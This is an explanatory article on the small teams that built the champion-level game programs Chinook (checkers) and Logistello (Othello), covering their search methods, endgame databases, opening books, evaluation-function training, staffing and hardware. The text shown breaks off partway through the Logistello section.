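# Small teams behind champion-beating programs in checkers, Othello and Scrabble: what they built and what it took

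## The games, and what counts as passing the best humans

During the 1990s, computer programs overtook the best human players at checkers, Othello and Scrabble. A group led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer at the University of Alberta in Canada built the checkers program, Chinook. Michael Buro wrote the Othello program, Logistello, and Brian Sheppard wrote the Scrabble program, Maven. The labour, money and computing these programs needed can help show how much more effort it takes to get a program from the level of a decent amateur past the champion.

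Only Chinook was a university project throughout. The biographical notes printed with Sheppard's essay on building Maven list Schaeffer as a professor at the University of Alberta, Buro as a scientist at the NEC Research Institute, a corporate laboratory in Princeton, New Jersey, and Sheppard as director of technology at Hasbro Interactive, the software arm of the toy company that sells Scrabble in North America. Buro had earlier earned a doctorate at the University of Paderborn in Germany. Sheppard's doctoral thesis at Maastricht University, *Towards Perfect Play of Scrabble* (2002), came years after Maven had become a strong player, and Schaeffer was one of its two supervisors.

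### The three games

Checkers, called draughts in Britain, is a two-player game played on 32 squares of an 8 × 8 board. Each side starts with twelve pieces, which move diagonally forward one square at a time. A piece that reaches the far row becomes a king and can also move backward. Players capture an opponent's piece by jumping over it, and they must capture whenever they can. A player who cannot move loses. Tournaments draw the first three moves at random from a list of 144 openings, because experts find the ordinary starting position dull.

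In *Solving the Game of Checkers*, Schaeffer and Lake (1996) worked out how many positions the game has. Each of the 32 squares can be empty or hold an ordinary piece or a king of either colour, which gives 5^32, or about 2 × 10^22, arrangements. Limiting each side to twelve pieces and excluding ordinary pieces from squares they cannot occupy reduces this to about 5 × 10^20. Many of these positions would never arise in sensible play, so they also left out lopsided positions and boards crowded with kings, which left slightly fewer than 10^18. A computer handling a million positions a second would still need more than 30,000 years to go through them.

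In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A new disc must trap one or more enemy discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player with no such move passes, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) estimates that there are roughly 10^58 possible games, based on about 10 legal moves at each of 58 turns. There are far fewer positions, about 10^28, because many games pass through the same ones. Buro's *Frequently asked questions about the match* says people find it harder to look ahead in Othello than in chess because a single move can change the colour of a large part of the board.

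Checkers and Othello hide nothing from the players and involve no chance, apart from the draw for the opening in checkers. Scrabble involves both hidden information and chance. Players form words from lettered tiles on a 15 × 15 board. The score for a play depends on the letters and the squares they cover, with a bonus for using seven tiles at once. Each player holds up to seven tiles, draws replacements from a bag that starts with 100, and cannot see the opponent's tiles. *Variance Decomposition and Replication In Scrabble* (2011) describes luck as a significant factor in how a game develops.

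The hidden tiles complicate even a nearly finished game. *Bluffing in Scrabble* (2025) analyses a position in which sixteen tiles are not yet on the board, seven on each rack and two in the bag. There are 411,840 ways to deal them, counting identical letters separately. Each player sees only their own rack and has to consider what the opponent would do with every other possible rack. Once the bag is empty, each player can work out the other's tiles, and Scrabble becomes a game of open information like checkers. According to Sheppard's article on Scrabble endgames, this last phase lasts fewer than fifteen turns, with about 200 legal moves at each.

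| | Checkers | Othello | Scrabble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | about 5 × 10^20 | about 10^28 | about 10^150 |
| Legal moves per turn | about 8, or 6 allowing for forced captures | about 10 | more than 700 on average |
| Length of a game | no fixed limit | about 60 moves | until the tiles run out |
| Hidden information | none | none | the opponent's tiles and the bag |
| Chance | only the draw for the opening | none | every draw from the bag |

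The number of positions is a poor guide to how hard a game is. Schaeffer and Lake illustrate this with a trivial version of Go in which players take turns filling a 361-square board and the first to fill 181 squares wins. It has about 10^170 positions and takes no skill. Scrabble is by far the largest of the three games in the table, yet a program can play it respectably with hardly any look-ahead. *The World's Fastest Scrabble Program* describes one that had no strategy and simply played the highest-scoring word it could find in a large dictionary. People rarely beat it. Holding the whole dictionary in memory gives a computer an advantage that has no equivalent in checkers or Othello.

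### How a program chooses a move

A checkers or Othello program chooses a move by looking ahead. Programmers measure how far in ply. One ply is one move by one player, so a two-ply search covers the program's move and the opponent's reply. No computer of the 1990s could follow every line to the end of the game. The search therefore stops at some depth, and a formula called an evaluation function scores the positions reached without looking further. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, used a weighted sum of board features. The most important was the difference in pieces, with a king worth one and a half ordinary pieces.

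Suppose that a program has three possible moves and that the opponent has three replies to each. The evaluation function gives the nine resulting positions these invented scores, where higher is better for the program:

| Program's move | Scores after the three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3, +5, +6 | +3 |
| B | +1, +9, +2 | +1 |
| C | +4, +7, +8 | +4 |

Move B can lead to the best position, at +9, but only if the opponent plays badly. A sensible opponent picks the reply with the lowest score, so each move is worth the lowest number in its row, and the program should play C.

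Alpha-beta search makes the same choice while examining fewer positions. The program examines all three replies to A and finds that A is worth +3. The first reply to B scores +1, so B is worth at most +1 and the program can skip the other two replies. It then examines all three replies to C, for a total of seven positions instead of nine. If it had started with C, it could have rejected A and B after one reply each and examined only five positions.

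The saving from alpha-beta search grows rapidly with depth. If there are *b* moves in each position, a full search of *d* ply covers about *b*^*d* positions. Alpha-beta search needs only about *b*^(*d*/2) if it examines the best moves first, so it reaches almost twice as deep in the same computing time, as Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007) explain in *Checkers Is Solved*. Samuel (1967) calculated the saving for checkers in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*. With eight moves per turn, a full ten-ply search would cover about a billion positions and take over 1,000 hours, while perfectly ordered alpha-beta search would need 66,000 positions and about five minutes. Real programs can only estimate the best order, but they can do it well. Forced captures reduce the average choice in checkers to about six moves, and Samuel's best ordering cut the effective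 number to 2.6, close to the ideal of about 2.4.

Stored knowledge can shorten the search at both ends of a game. An opening book is a set of prepared moves for the start. An endgame database is a table with the exact result of every position in which few pieces remain. To build one for checkers, a program starts with the 120 positions that have a single piece on the board, which are trivially decided. It uses those to solve the 6,972 positions with two pieces, then continues to positions with more pieces. When a search reaches a position in the table, the program gets an exact result instead of an estimate. In checkers this happens early, because compulsory captures clear the board quickly. An Othello board fills up as the game goes on, so Othello programs instead search the last moves through to the end.

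A Scrabble program cannot search this way while the opponent's tiles are unknown. It can instead simulate many random continuations after each candidate move and choose the move with the best average result. Sheppard calls this method statistical lookahead and tentatively credits Maven with its first use in game playing.

### Winning a game, winning a match, being superhuman and solving

The human range in a game runs from a competent amateur to the best living player, and a program has crossed it when it reliably beats that player. Checkers programs reached the lower end by 1959, when Samuel had one that could learn to play a better-than-average game in eight or ten hours of machine play. They did not pass the upper end until the 1990s; Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues judge that Chinook was much stronger than every human player by 1996. The crossing took nearly four decades, but researchers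 largely ignored checkers for more than 25 of those years, so the elapsed time is a poor measure of how much work it required.

A program is superhuman if we should expect it to beat the best human over a match long enough to rule out luck. One win against a strong player is weak evidence of this, since strong players blunder and, in Scrabble, draw bad tiles. A match victory over a champion is better evidence, but a short match leaves room for luck, and the champion may be unwell. Showing that a program is superhuman takes many games or careful analysis of both sides' errors. Matches need to be long in Scrabble because of the luck of the tiles, and in checkers because top players so rarely lose. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues count three losses by the world champion Marion Tinsley between 1950 and 1991.

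Solving a game means determining its result under perfect play, regardless of how well humans play it. Researchers distinguish three levels. In an ultra-weakly solved game, they know the result from the starting position but not necessarily how to achieve it. Hex on large boards, for example, is a proven first-player win, but nobody knows the winning strategy. A weakly solved game also has a known strategy for getting that result from the start, and a strongly solved game has one for every position. Checkers and Othello are now weakly solved, both as draws, but programs overtook the human champions without these proofs.

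Solving a game does not guarantee good results against people. A program with a weak solution to checkers will never lose, but the proof does not necessarily include a way to win after the opponent makes a losing mistake. Schaeffer and Lake proposed a further level, ultra-strongly solved, in which the program also improves its chances of doing better than the theoretical result against a fallible opponent.

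Confusing these achievements did damage in checkers. In 1962 Samuel's program won a game against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, Connecticut. An IBM publication described Nealey as a former state champion and one of the country's foremost players. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, which reproduces a passage from Schaeffer's 1997 book on Chinook, Nealey did not win the state title until 1966 and had never played in the US championship. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* now calls him a "self-described" master.

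The game was poorly played. Nealey was heading for a draw when, on the sixteenth move, he advanced the last piece guarding his back row and gave the program a free king. Chinook later found the forced win with only an eleven-ply search. Later in the game, Samuel's program made a serious mistake that would have allowed a draw, but Nealey missed the chance. In a six-game rematch by mail the following year, Nealey won one game and drew the other five.

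Schaeffer had some interest in playing down an earlier program, but Samuel himself wrote in his 1967 paper that the program could not outplay the best humans. He reported a 1965 match in which the world champion, Walter Hellman, won all four games by mail and drew one hurried game across the board. The Alberta account dates the match to 1966 and adds that the program lost four games to Hellman's challenger, Derek Oldbury.

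Popular writers took little notice. In 1979 the author Richard Restak described an improved version of Samuel's program as "virtually unbeatable", and other magazines and books made similar claims. Researchers moved to chess, partly because they believed checkers was finished. At a conference in 1992, Schaeffer asked a member of Canada's main science funding agency why it had turned down an application to use checkers for artificial intelligence research. The reply began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?"

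## How the Alberta team built Chinook

Schaeffer had once believed much the same. In the winter of 1988 two colleagues at the University of Alberta, Joe Culberson and Duane Szafron, asked him over lunch what had become of computer checkers. In *One Jump Ahead*, his history of the project, Schaeffer (2009) recalls answering that someone named Samuel had written a program good enough to compete with the best players, and that nobody cared about a children's game anyway.

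### From chess to checkers

At the time Schaeffer was a chess programmer and a master-level player. He had assumed that a program would play well if he gave it enough of his own chess knowledge. Prodigy, which he wrote with a fellow student, contained a good deal of chess knowledge but lost every game at the 1981 North American Computer Chess Championship. He designed its successor, Phoenix, with little chess knowledge so that it could examine as many positions as possible. Phoenix beat Prodigy game after game, and in 1986 it tied for first place in the World Computer Chess Championship, running on up to thirty computers.

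This approach favoured whoever had the most hardware. By 1989 Schaeffer's main rivals had more money, staff and computing time, and IBM was about to hire the team behind Deep Thought, the chess program that became Deep Blue. Phoenix finished in the middle of the field at the world championship that May, and Schaeffer had stopped enjoying the work. Checkers was a simpler game that posed the same research problems, and chess programmers had neglected it. Schaeffer writes that his true reason for switching was "I could win", though he could also give plenty of valid scientific ones.

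Schaeffer also wondered whether anyone could solve checkers. He, Culberson and Szafron had been meeting for an hour a week to discuss it. For one early experiment, he wrote a program to count the positions that can arise in legal play with all 24 pieces still on the board. He expected a few thousand. After an hour the count had reached a few million, and he stopped the program. The experiments left the group with a fairly sophisticated checkers program that could not yet play a complete game.

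A Computer Olympiad in London in August 1989 gave the team a reason to finish Chinook. David Levy, president of the International Computer Chess Association, was recruiting entrants. Schaeffer started work on a proper playing program on 2 June, two days after the chess championship ended.

Progress was quick at first. In August 1990, fourteen months after the project began, Chinook won the Mississippi State Open. The next week it came second to Tinsley in the US championship, which earned it the right to challenge him for the world title. Schaeffer writes in his 1991 article *Checkers* that the team got through its first year with interested students and whatever equipment was available.

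Progress then stalled. In *Prelude to Disaster*, a chapter of his book, Schaeffer describes the project as in crisis a few months before the 1992 match with Tinsley. The program was full of bugs and had not improved, and he now thought luck had played a large part in the 1990 result. The part-time group had needed little more than a year to build one of the strongest checkers players in the world, but then spent four more years trying to catch up with Tinsley. Most of the engineering described below was done in those four years.

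### The search

Much of Chinook's search came from chess. *A World Championship Caliber Checkers Program* (Schaeffer, Culberson and colleagues, 1992) notes that many chess techniques apply directly to checkers. Chinook ran an alpha-beta search repeatedly, each time to a greater depth, until its time ran out. It stored the positions it had examined so that it did not have to analyse them again when a different order of moves reached them. It also kept statistics on which moves had turned out well elsewhere in the search and tried those first, a technique called the history heuristic that Schaeffer had invented for chess.

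According to Schaeffer and Lake, Chinook searched to an average minimum depth of 19 ply at the tournament speed of thirty moves an hour. It cut short lines that looked clearly bad and searched interesting ones further, often to 30 ply or more. In 1990 the minimum depth in the opening had been 15 ply.

The published figures for search depth in the years in between differ slightly. Propp, a mathematician who attended the 1994 match, gives a basic depth of 17 ply for 1992 and 19 for 1994 in his report on the match, *Chinook*. Schaeffer's game-by-game account of the 1992 match, *Man Versus Machine*, repeatedly mentions searches of 19 ply or more and gives 17 as the depth a backup machine reached. Chinook probably reached 19 ply on its main machine by 1992, and somewhat more on the faster one it used two years later.

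Paul Lu wrote the software that let several processors share a search, each taking a different branch of the tree of possible moves. With eight processors in 1992, Chinook could search up to two ply deeper than at earlier events. The gain varied by position, because there are few branches to share when a player has few legal moves. Propp watched the 1994 machine's activity display and saw all sixteen processors busy at some moments and only a handful at others.

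Parallel computing also introduced a new kind of bug. During the 1992 match, Chinook froze in the middle of a game, and the team had to forfeit. They spent a weekend trying to reproduce the fault and failed. When it happened again, they examined the frozen program and suspected that the alarm that signaled Chinook to move had gone off while a processor was printing, leaving the program waiting for that printing to finish before it could print its move. They added code to prevent this and never saw the fault again, though they could not prove that they had found the cause. While looking for it, they also found an unrelated error that had been slowing the search as much as threefold in some positions.

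Deciding where to stop the search was a harder problem. If the search ends halfway through an exchange of pieces, the evaluation function scores a position that is about to change substantially. The team collected positions in which the function was likely to be badly wrong and wrote a program to look for features those positions shared. One tactic accounted for roughly half of the errors. Two others accounted for another quarter, and simple patterns were enough to handle them.

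A common tactic in checkers is the two-for-one, in which a player gives up a piece and then makes a double jump, for a net gain of one piece. A rule that catches a single example is easy to write, but a program has to consider 28 of the 32 squares to recognise every case, and the team's hand-written rules were full of mistakes. Running a small extra search at every position would have worked, but it required too much computation, and most positions contain no two-for-one.

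So they did those searches in advance. They reduced the relevant features of a position to eight million combinations. For each one, a program set up a partial board (requiring a white piece on a certain square, for example) and searched it to see whether the two-for-one worked. Each yes-or-no answer took one bit, so the whole table fitted into a megabyte.

During a game, Chinook converted the position into an index and looked up the bit. If the bit was "no", Chinook evaluated the position as usual. If it was "yes", the side to move could win a piece, so Chinook searched further, because the opponent might get a strong position in return or have a two-for-one of their own. Together with the simpler patterns, the table cut major evaluation errors by about 75%.

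### The evaluation function

Nobody on the team played checkers well enough to supply the knowledge a champion needs. Schaeffer called himself a novice, and the best player on the 1994 team was a moderate club player. They relied on their checkers expert, Norman Treloar, to design the program's knowledge of the game. Schaeffer thought Treloar contributed more than anyone else to the 1992 version.

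Chinook's evaluation function was a weighted sum of 25 components, as Samuel's had been a weighted sum. Chinook divided the game into four phases, each with its own weights, so the team had to set at least a hundred numbers. The total was in points, each worth a hundredth of a piece. Schaeffer began to worry when Chinook was 20 points down, regarded 50 as serious and thought a game probably over at 75.

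The team set the weights by hand after long discussions with Treloar. They had also tried setting them automatically, using linear equations, neural networks and genetic algorithms (which combine the best settings in a population to produce better ones). None of these matched the hand-tuned version, although automatic methods had worked in Othello and backgammon. The team hoped never to tune an evaluation function by hand again.

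Mistakes in the evaluation function were hard to notice. If a bug makes a good position look bad, the search usually picks something else, and nobody sees the wrong number unless it becomes the final score, so such bugs can survive for years. After the 1992 match, the team tested every component separately and was surprised to find several glaring errors, some of which could have made Chinook lose games.

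A week before the match against Tinsley, Chinook lost to a player named Cravens at the US Open. The loss exposed a long-standing error in how the program evaluated positions in which one side was a piece down. The team fixed it during the tournament, and Chinook won its next five matches. Schaeffer was convinced that Tinsley would have won easily without the fix.

The team improvised some changes during the match against Tinsley. In two of the early games, Chinook underestimated the danger to "loose men", pieces that an enemy king can attack from behind. The team wrote new code for this and tested it overnight. The tests showed that the code did no harm but not clearly that it helped, and the team added it anyway. Chinook then won a game in which the new code could have mattered, and Schaeffer wondered whether it had. Later in the match, when Chinook was behind, he adjusted the program to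 steer away from published lines and then to avoid exchanging pieces, hoping for more complicated games.

### The endgame databases

Robert Lake did most of the work on Chinook's endgame databases, the part of the program its builders valued most. In *Reviving the Game of Checkers*, Schaeffer, Culberson and colleagues (1991) call knowledge the program's weak point and say the databases did much to make up for it.

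The calculation works backwards from finished games. Lake, Schaeffer and Lu, in *Solving Large Retrograde Analysis Problems Using a Network of Workstations*, give the method. Suppose that the tables for up to six pieces are finished and the team wants the one for seven:

1. Mark every seven-piece position as unknown.
2. Take the positions in which the player to move can capture. Captures are compulsory and remove at least one piece, so every legal move leads to a table that is already complete. The best result available is the value of the position. This settles about half of them.
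3. Go through the others. If any move leads to a position that the player making it is known to win, mark the position as a win. If every move leads to a position that the opponent wins, mark it as a loss.
4. Repeat step 3, since each new result may settle others, until a complete pass changes nothing. Mark whatever is still unknown as a draw, because neither player can force a win from it.

Early passes find the wins closest to a capture, and later passes find those further away. The method uses no evaluation function, so only bugs and hardware faults can cause errors.

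The endgame databases were hard to compute because of their size. Checkers has about 35 billion positions with seven pieces and 406 billion with eight. Each position needs two bits during the calculation, so computing all the eight-piece positions together would have taken more than 100 gigabytes of memory. It would also have taken a single workstation decades. According to *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases* (Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, 2004), 32 megabytes was a lot of memory in the early 1990s, and a one-gigabyte disk was new and very expensive.

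The team got round this by using the rules of checkers to divide the problem into smaller parts. They first separated positions by the number of pieces on each side, since only a capture can change that, and then by the number of kings. An ordinary piece can become a king but a king never becomes an ordinary piece again, so they could solve the positions with the most kings first and use the results for the rest. Finally, they divided positions by how far each side's most advanced ordinary piece had travelled. Ordinary pieces never retreat, so the team could start with the positions where these pieces were furthest forward and work back. When both sides have ordinary pieces, this produces up to 49 slices.

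For example, there are 11.8 billion eight-piece positions with three kings and an ordinary piece against two kings and two ordinary pieces. Solving them all at once, together with their mirror images with the colours reversed, would have taken 5.9 gigabytes of memory, but the largest slice needed only 243 megabytes. That was still too much for most workstations, so the program loaded each slice in pages of 32,768 positions and kept only a few megabytes in memory at a time. An ordinary workstation could then do any part of the job, and a network of them could do many parts at once.

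Chinook also had to read the results during play, so the team had to compress them tightly while keeping them quick to look up. The files stored only the results, and a formula turned each position into a number that gave the place of its result in the file. Five results fit into one byte, because three possible values for each make 243 combinations and a byte can hold 256 values. The remaining 13 values encoded long runs of identical results. In 1991 Schaeffer had expected the eight-piece set to need at least 15 to 20 gigabytes of disk. The finished databases took 5.6 gigabytes, or about ten positions for every bit.

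Chinook's endgame databases held about 40 billion positions for the 1992 match, covering all endings with up to seven pieces and some with eight. Schaeffer wrote in his match report that the four-against-four endings were roughly 40% complete, which suggests a larger total, since those endings alone number 111 billion. By the 1994 match the team had finished them, and Chinook was using 148 billion positions. The full set for up to eight pieces came to 443,748,401,247. Schaeffer and colleagues later gave 1993 as the date of completion, but this must be a mistake, because Propp found Lake still adding to the databases at the end of August 1994.

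The 1992 databases contained errors, which the team discovered only after the match. The result of the first game against Tinsley had depended on some of the wrong values, and Chinook was lucky to draw. The team repaired the files before continuing.

Even a three-minute search from the starting position reached positions in the databases. In most games, Chinook could determine the result, usually a draw, within the first ten moves. After a few moves, reading from disk limited its speed more than calculation did.

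Chinook gave every drawing move the same score, so once it found a draw, it could not pick out the moves that would be most difficult for the opponent. At the 1990 US championship, it declared eight of its 32 games drawn by the tenth move, yet two of those opponents later made mistakes and lost. In other games, the equal scores led Chinook to give up good chances.

The team's first remedy was to rank drawn positions with the evaluation function. For 1994 they added a shallower search with the databases switched off, which showed how a draw might look to someone without them. They scaled the result to between minus a tenth and plus a third of a piece, so Chinook could choose a draw full of traps over an undecided position where it had only a slight advantage.

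### The opening book

The opening book took the most human labour. Schaeffer reported in 1991 that it had taken more than 75% of the time spent on Chinook over the previous six months, and he expected the share to rise. Checkers players had been publishing opening analysis for over a century, but the literature was unreliable, and none of the grandmaster games were available in machine-readable form. Treloar went through the book line by line, correcting errors and filling gaps, and a grandmaster had to approve any new move before Chinook played it in a tournament.

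Chinook could not rely only on copying good moves, because opponents studied its past games and it needed alternatives to avoid their prepared lines. It also tended to play new openings, some of which people knew to be losing for reasons its search could not find. The team did not want to stop it from trying new openings, so they kept an "anti-book" of moves it must never play.

The opening was Chinook's biggest weakness in 1992, and mistakes there led to three of its four losses. In one game it followed a line that experts considered weak, taken from a published manual. In another, Tinsley played familiar moves in an unfamiliar order, which led to an intermediate position missing from its opening book. Chinook had to find its own defence and chose a poor one.

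After the match, Schaeffer approached Martin Bryant, an English programmer whose commercial program Colossus was probably the second-best in the world. Bryant had built a large opening library over several years, mostly from published play, and had used Colossus to check many of the positions. Propp describes the deal as a swap that gave Chinook the library and Colossus the six-piece endgame database. Bryant joined the team, and Chinook's opening knowledge grew twelvefold. By 1996, Chinook's opening book held 60,000 positions.

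Chinook spent several months checking the new material, searching each position to at least 19 ply using the databases. The searches led to several hundred corrections, mostly in positions where the published analysis had missed a way to save a draw.

The same searches turned up possible surprises, which checkers players call cooks. Tinsley remembered the literature so well that known moves were unlikely to beat him, so the team wanted moves that were new, or old and forgotten, and that he was likely to allow. Chinook flagged more than 2,000 candidates. People then judged each one by hand, considering how likely the position was to come up and how much the move would gain. They kept fewer than 100 for closer study. The team ended with strong winning attempts in eight of the 144 tournament openings, and about 30 other moves that led only to a draw but might catch Tinsley off guard.

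The team was careful to keep its new work on Chinook secret. At the US championship in August 1994, Schaeffer switched off some of the new features so that Tinsley would not see them before the match.

### People, machines and money

By 1991 seven people had worked on Chinook, with varying degrees of commitment. Schaeffer led the project throughout. He named Treloar, Lake, Lu and himself as the main architects of the 1992 version, and credited Culberson, Szafron, Brent Knight and Steve Sutphen with major contributions. By 1994 Schaeffer's former master's student Lu was studying for a doctorate in Toronto, Lake was a research associate in Edmonton, and Bryant was working in England. Two grandmasters, Derek Oldbury and Norman Wexler, gave advice, and a volunteer grandmaster served as a consultant.

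Schaeffer thought that faster progress required a full-time grandmaster, preferably one of the ten best players in the world, and full-time programmers in place of students. He also wanted money for travel and for matches against strong opponents. In 1991 he conservatively estimated that the project could use $100,000 a year, on top of free computing from a sponsor. This figure was an appeal to sponsors and does not show what the team spent. It also leaves out the professors' salaries, which the university was paying anyway.

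The Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council of Canada provided the grant named in the 1991 article, which does not give the amount. Schaeffer also acknowledges support from the University of Alberta and its computing department, the computer maker Silicon Graphics, the Dutch national research organisation, the computer science department at Maastricht, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, and IBM.

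Silicon Graphics supplied the machines for both matches with Tinsley:

| | August 1992 | August 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the machine | $300,000 | about $500,000 |
| Processors | 8, at 30 MHz | 16, at 150 MHz |
| Memory | 256 megabytes | 1 gigabyte |
| Endgame positions | about 40 billion | 148 billion |
| Opening book | the team's own | 12 times larger, with material from Colossus |

The company sponsored the 1992 match and lent the 1994 machine, which the team had to return afterwards. Chinook had already qualified in 1990 to play Tinsley without such hardware. The expensive machines let it search deeper during the matches, but the team did not use them to build the program.

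Building the databases took a different kind of computing, spread over months and years. The work peaked in 1992, with more than 200 processors running, according to *Checker is solved*. Schaeffer writes on the University of Alberta's *About Me* page that the project depended heavily on machines in the United States and Switzerland, and that Canadian researchers had no access to anything comparable. In the weeks before the 1994 match, he borrowed idle time on hundreds of computers around the world.

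Few records describe the computer time Livermore provided. Schaeffer thanks Eugene Brooks for the laboratory's support. Propp describes idle Livermore computers working on endgames through the night before the 1994 match. By morning they had finished another half a billion positions, which were sent to Boston over telephone lines. That was only about 0.1 per cent of the full eight-piece set, so we can't infer much about Livermore's total contribution from that night. Neither Schaeffer nor Propp gives the number of machines or hours.

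Schaeffer spent the six months before that match in Maastricht, working on Chinook full time and away from his wife and young daughter. He said he would never do it again. By then the program had grown to about 50,000 lines of code, and Propp estimated that Schaeffer, Bryant, Lake and Lu had together worked tens of thousands of hours on it.

The match ended after six draws, when Tinsley withdrew because of illness and the title passed to Chinook. The organisers had paid only Schaeffer's expenses. He paid for the others' food and lodging out of grant money, and some of them stayed with friends in the Boston area to save on hotels. The team planned to keep enlarging the databases over the following year, to 450 billion positions. By then they would run out of disk space, and they could not afford more.

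## How Michael Buro built Logistello

Logistello took far fewer people than Chinook. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, calls it "a one-person effort". In *Frequently asked questions about the match*, Buro describes himself as "a lousy Othello player" who did not dare to interfere with the program's choice of openings.

Buro relied mostly on statistical analysis of games that Othello programs had played, rather than on expertise like Treloar's or hand-tuning like the Chinook team's.

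### From a doctorate to a corporate laboratory

Buro finished a master's degree at the Technical University of Aachen in 1990 and his doctorate at Paderborn in 1994, according to the University of Alberta's *Michael Buro, PhD*. On the program's home page, *LOGISTELLO* (2002), he writes that he worked on the code from 1992 to 1998, after some first experiments in 1991. The main stages, taken from that page and from *Tournament Results*, were:

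| Year | Development |
|---|---|
| 1991 | First experiments with combining features statistically |
| 1993 | Pattern tables, combined by logistic regression; first tournament win |
| 1994 | ProbCut, a way of skipping unpromising lines; automatic opening book |
| 1995 | Larger patterns, of ten squares |
| 1996 | Multi-ProbCut |
| 1997 | New evaluation function with over a million weights; match with the world champion |
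| 1998 | Retirement from tournaments, in January |

The 1995 paper *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions* gives Buro's address as the NEC Research Institute, so he had joined by then. He therefore built the first tournament-winning version as a doctoral student, but added Multi-ProbCut and the final evaluation function while NEC was paying him. In *About the players*, he writes that at NEC he "considerably improved" the methods from his thesis.

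*Michael Buro's Publication List* includes papers on data compression and logic from the years when he was developing Logistello, so he probably did not work on Othello full-time and the program probably took fewer person-years than calendar years.

In the 1995 paper, Buro thanks his wife Karen for answering many of his statistical questions, and his colleague Igor Đurđanović for discussions that led to considerable improvements. Đurđanović's own Othello program, REV, played in many of the games that Buro used as data. The developers of the best programs also discussed their methods openly, and Buro gave these discussions much of the credit for the rapid progress in computer Othello during the 1990s.

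### Patterns

Strong Othello players pay particular attention to stable discs, mobility and parity. A stable disc is one the opponent can never flip, such as any disc in a corner. Mobility is the number of legal moves a player has, and a player with few may soon have to give up a corner. Parity concerns who will make the last move, either in the whole game or in one enclosed region of the board. The last move is an advantage because the opponent cannot reply to it.

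A programmer could write a rule to measure each of these. Buro (2000), in *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning*, describes a different approach. He chose fixed groups of squares, called patterns, and had the computer work out how much every arrangement of discs within them was worth. The patterns were:

- all diagonals of four to eight squares
- all rows and columns except the ones along the edges
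- each edge, together with the two squares diagonally inside its corners
- blocks of 3 × 3 and 2 × 5 squares in the corners

The lines mainly capture mobility. The other patterns deal with corners, edges and parity.

Each square is white, black or empty, so a row of eight squares has 3^8 = 6,561 possible configurations and a 3 × 3 corner has 3^9 = 19,683. Logistello stored a weight for every configuration that had come up often enough in its data. The patterns fit on the board in 46 places, counting rotations and reflections. To evaluate a position, the program looked up one weight for each place and added them up, along with a small term that depended on whether the number of empty squares was odd or even.

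The value of a configuration can change during a game, so Buro divided the game into 13 stages by the number of discs on the board and gave each stage its own weights. Mirror images shared a single weight, and the total came to about 1.2 million. In *From Simple Features to Sophisticated Evaluation Functions*, he gives about 1.5 million for a version very similar to the one that played the world champion.

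The program could look up a weight quickly. If white counts as 0, empty as 1 and black as 2, the squares of a pattern form a number in base three, and that number gives the weight's position in the table. A move affects only some of the patterns, so the program had to recalculate only those numbers. The tables were also small. Each weight took two bytes, and a ten-square pattern needed about 1.5 megabytes for all 13 stages.

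Buro took part of this idea from the earlier Othello programs IAGO and BILL, which stored precomputed values for every configuration of an edge. He extended the method to other shapes and estimated the weights from data.

The approach suits Othello especially well because small groups of neighbouring squares contain much of what matters in a position. Buro points out that in chess even a simple fact, such as one piece attacking another, takes a long description in terms of what is on each square. This may partly explain why automatic tuning worked for him when it had failed with Chinook's hand-designed features.

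### Where the training positions came from

Buro needed many positions with known results to estimate the weights. Over two years, early versions of Logistello and REV played about 60,000 games. Buro writes that it took 10 to 20 minutes to produce and label about 42 new positions, roughly the number in one game. At that rate, the games would have produced about 2.5 million positions and taken 10,000 to 20,000 hours of computing. A single workstation running day and night would have needed 14 to 27 months, so a doctoral student with access to a few machines could do the job.

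The games needed to contain mistakes. Good players know corners are valuable and rarely give one away for nothing. In a collection of their games, neither side has a clear advantage in corners for long, so a statistical method would give corners little weight. Buro had the programs start from every possible seven-move opening, most of which were already better for one side. The short thinking times also led to some serious errors.

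He then labelled every position in a game with the final result. This works well near the end, but an early position might be winning even though the player later lost through a blunder. Buro reduced this problem by having the programs search the last 20 moves through to the end, so the result was correct from that point on. He also used newer versions and longer searches from time to time to find and correct obvious errors in the old games.

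He also merged all the games into one tree, so the label of each position depended on every continuation that the programs had tried from it. If a player reached the same position in two games, chose different moves, and won one game and lost the other, the position counted as a win because a winning move was available.

Buro kept adding to the collection of positions. He used about 11 million for the fit described in his paper on evaluation functions, and mentions 17 million in the notes to the source code he released in 2002. In July 1997, a few weeks before the match with the world champion, he added unusual positions to fill gaps in the tables.

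### Fitting a million weights

Until 1997 the evaluation function estimated a player's chance of winning. The new one predicted the final difference in discs, and Buro fitted it by linear regression. This means choosing the weights that make the average squared error as small as possible:

E = (1/N) × Σ (r − p)²

Here N is the number of training positions, r is a position's label, and p is the prediction, the sum of the weights for all the configurations in that position.

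For a small example, take an invented program with only two patterns, the top edge and a long diagonal. One configuration of the edge is called E1 and one configuration of the diagonal is called D1. All the others have a weight of zero. There are three training positions:

| Position | Edge in configuration E1 | Diagonal in configuration D1 | Final disc difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | +12 |
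| 2 | yes | no | +8 |
| 3 | no | yes | +4 |

Averaging the results for each configuration separately is the simplest method, but it overestimates the first position. Positions with E1 average +10 and positions with D1 average +8, so the weights add up to +18, while the true result was +12. Both configurations occurred in that position, so each average includes the other configuration's contribution. Regression fits both weights at once. It gives E1 a weight of 8 and D1 a weight of 4, which matches all three results exactly.

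Solving directly for more than a million weights is impractical, so Buro used gradient descent, which improves them a little at a time. In the example, both weights start at zero and the errors are 12, 8 and 4. The average error is 10 in the positions with E1 and 8 in those with D1. If each weight moves by half its average error, E1 becomes 5 and D1 becomes 4. The errors are now 3, 3 and 0, so the next step raises E1 to 6.5 and D1 to 4.75. D1 is now too high, but further steps bring it back towards 4 while E1 approaches 8.

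For Logistello, 250 such steps took about 30 hours on one 333 MHz Pentium II processor. By that stage, fitting the weights took little time compared with producing the positions.

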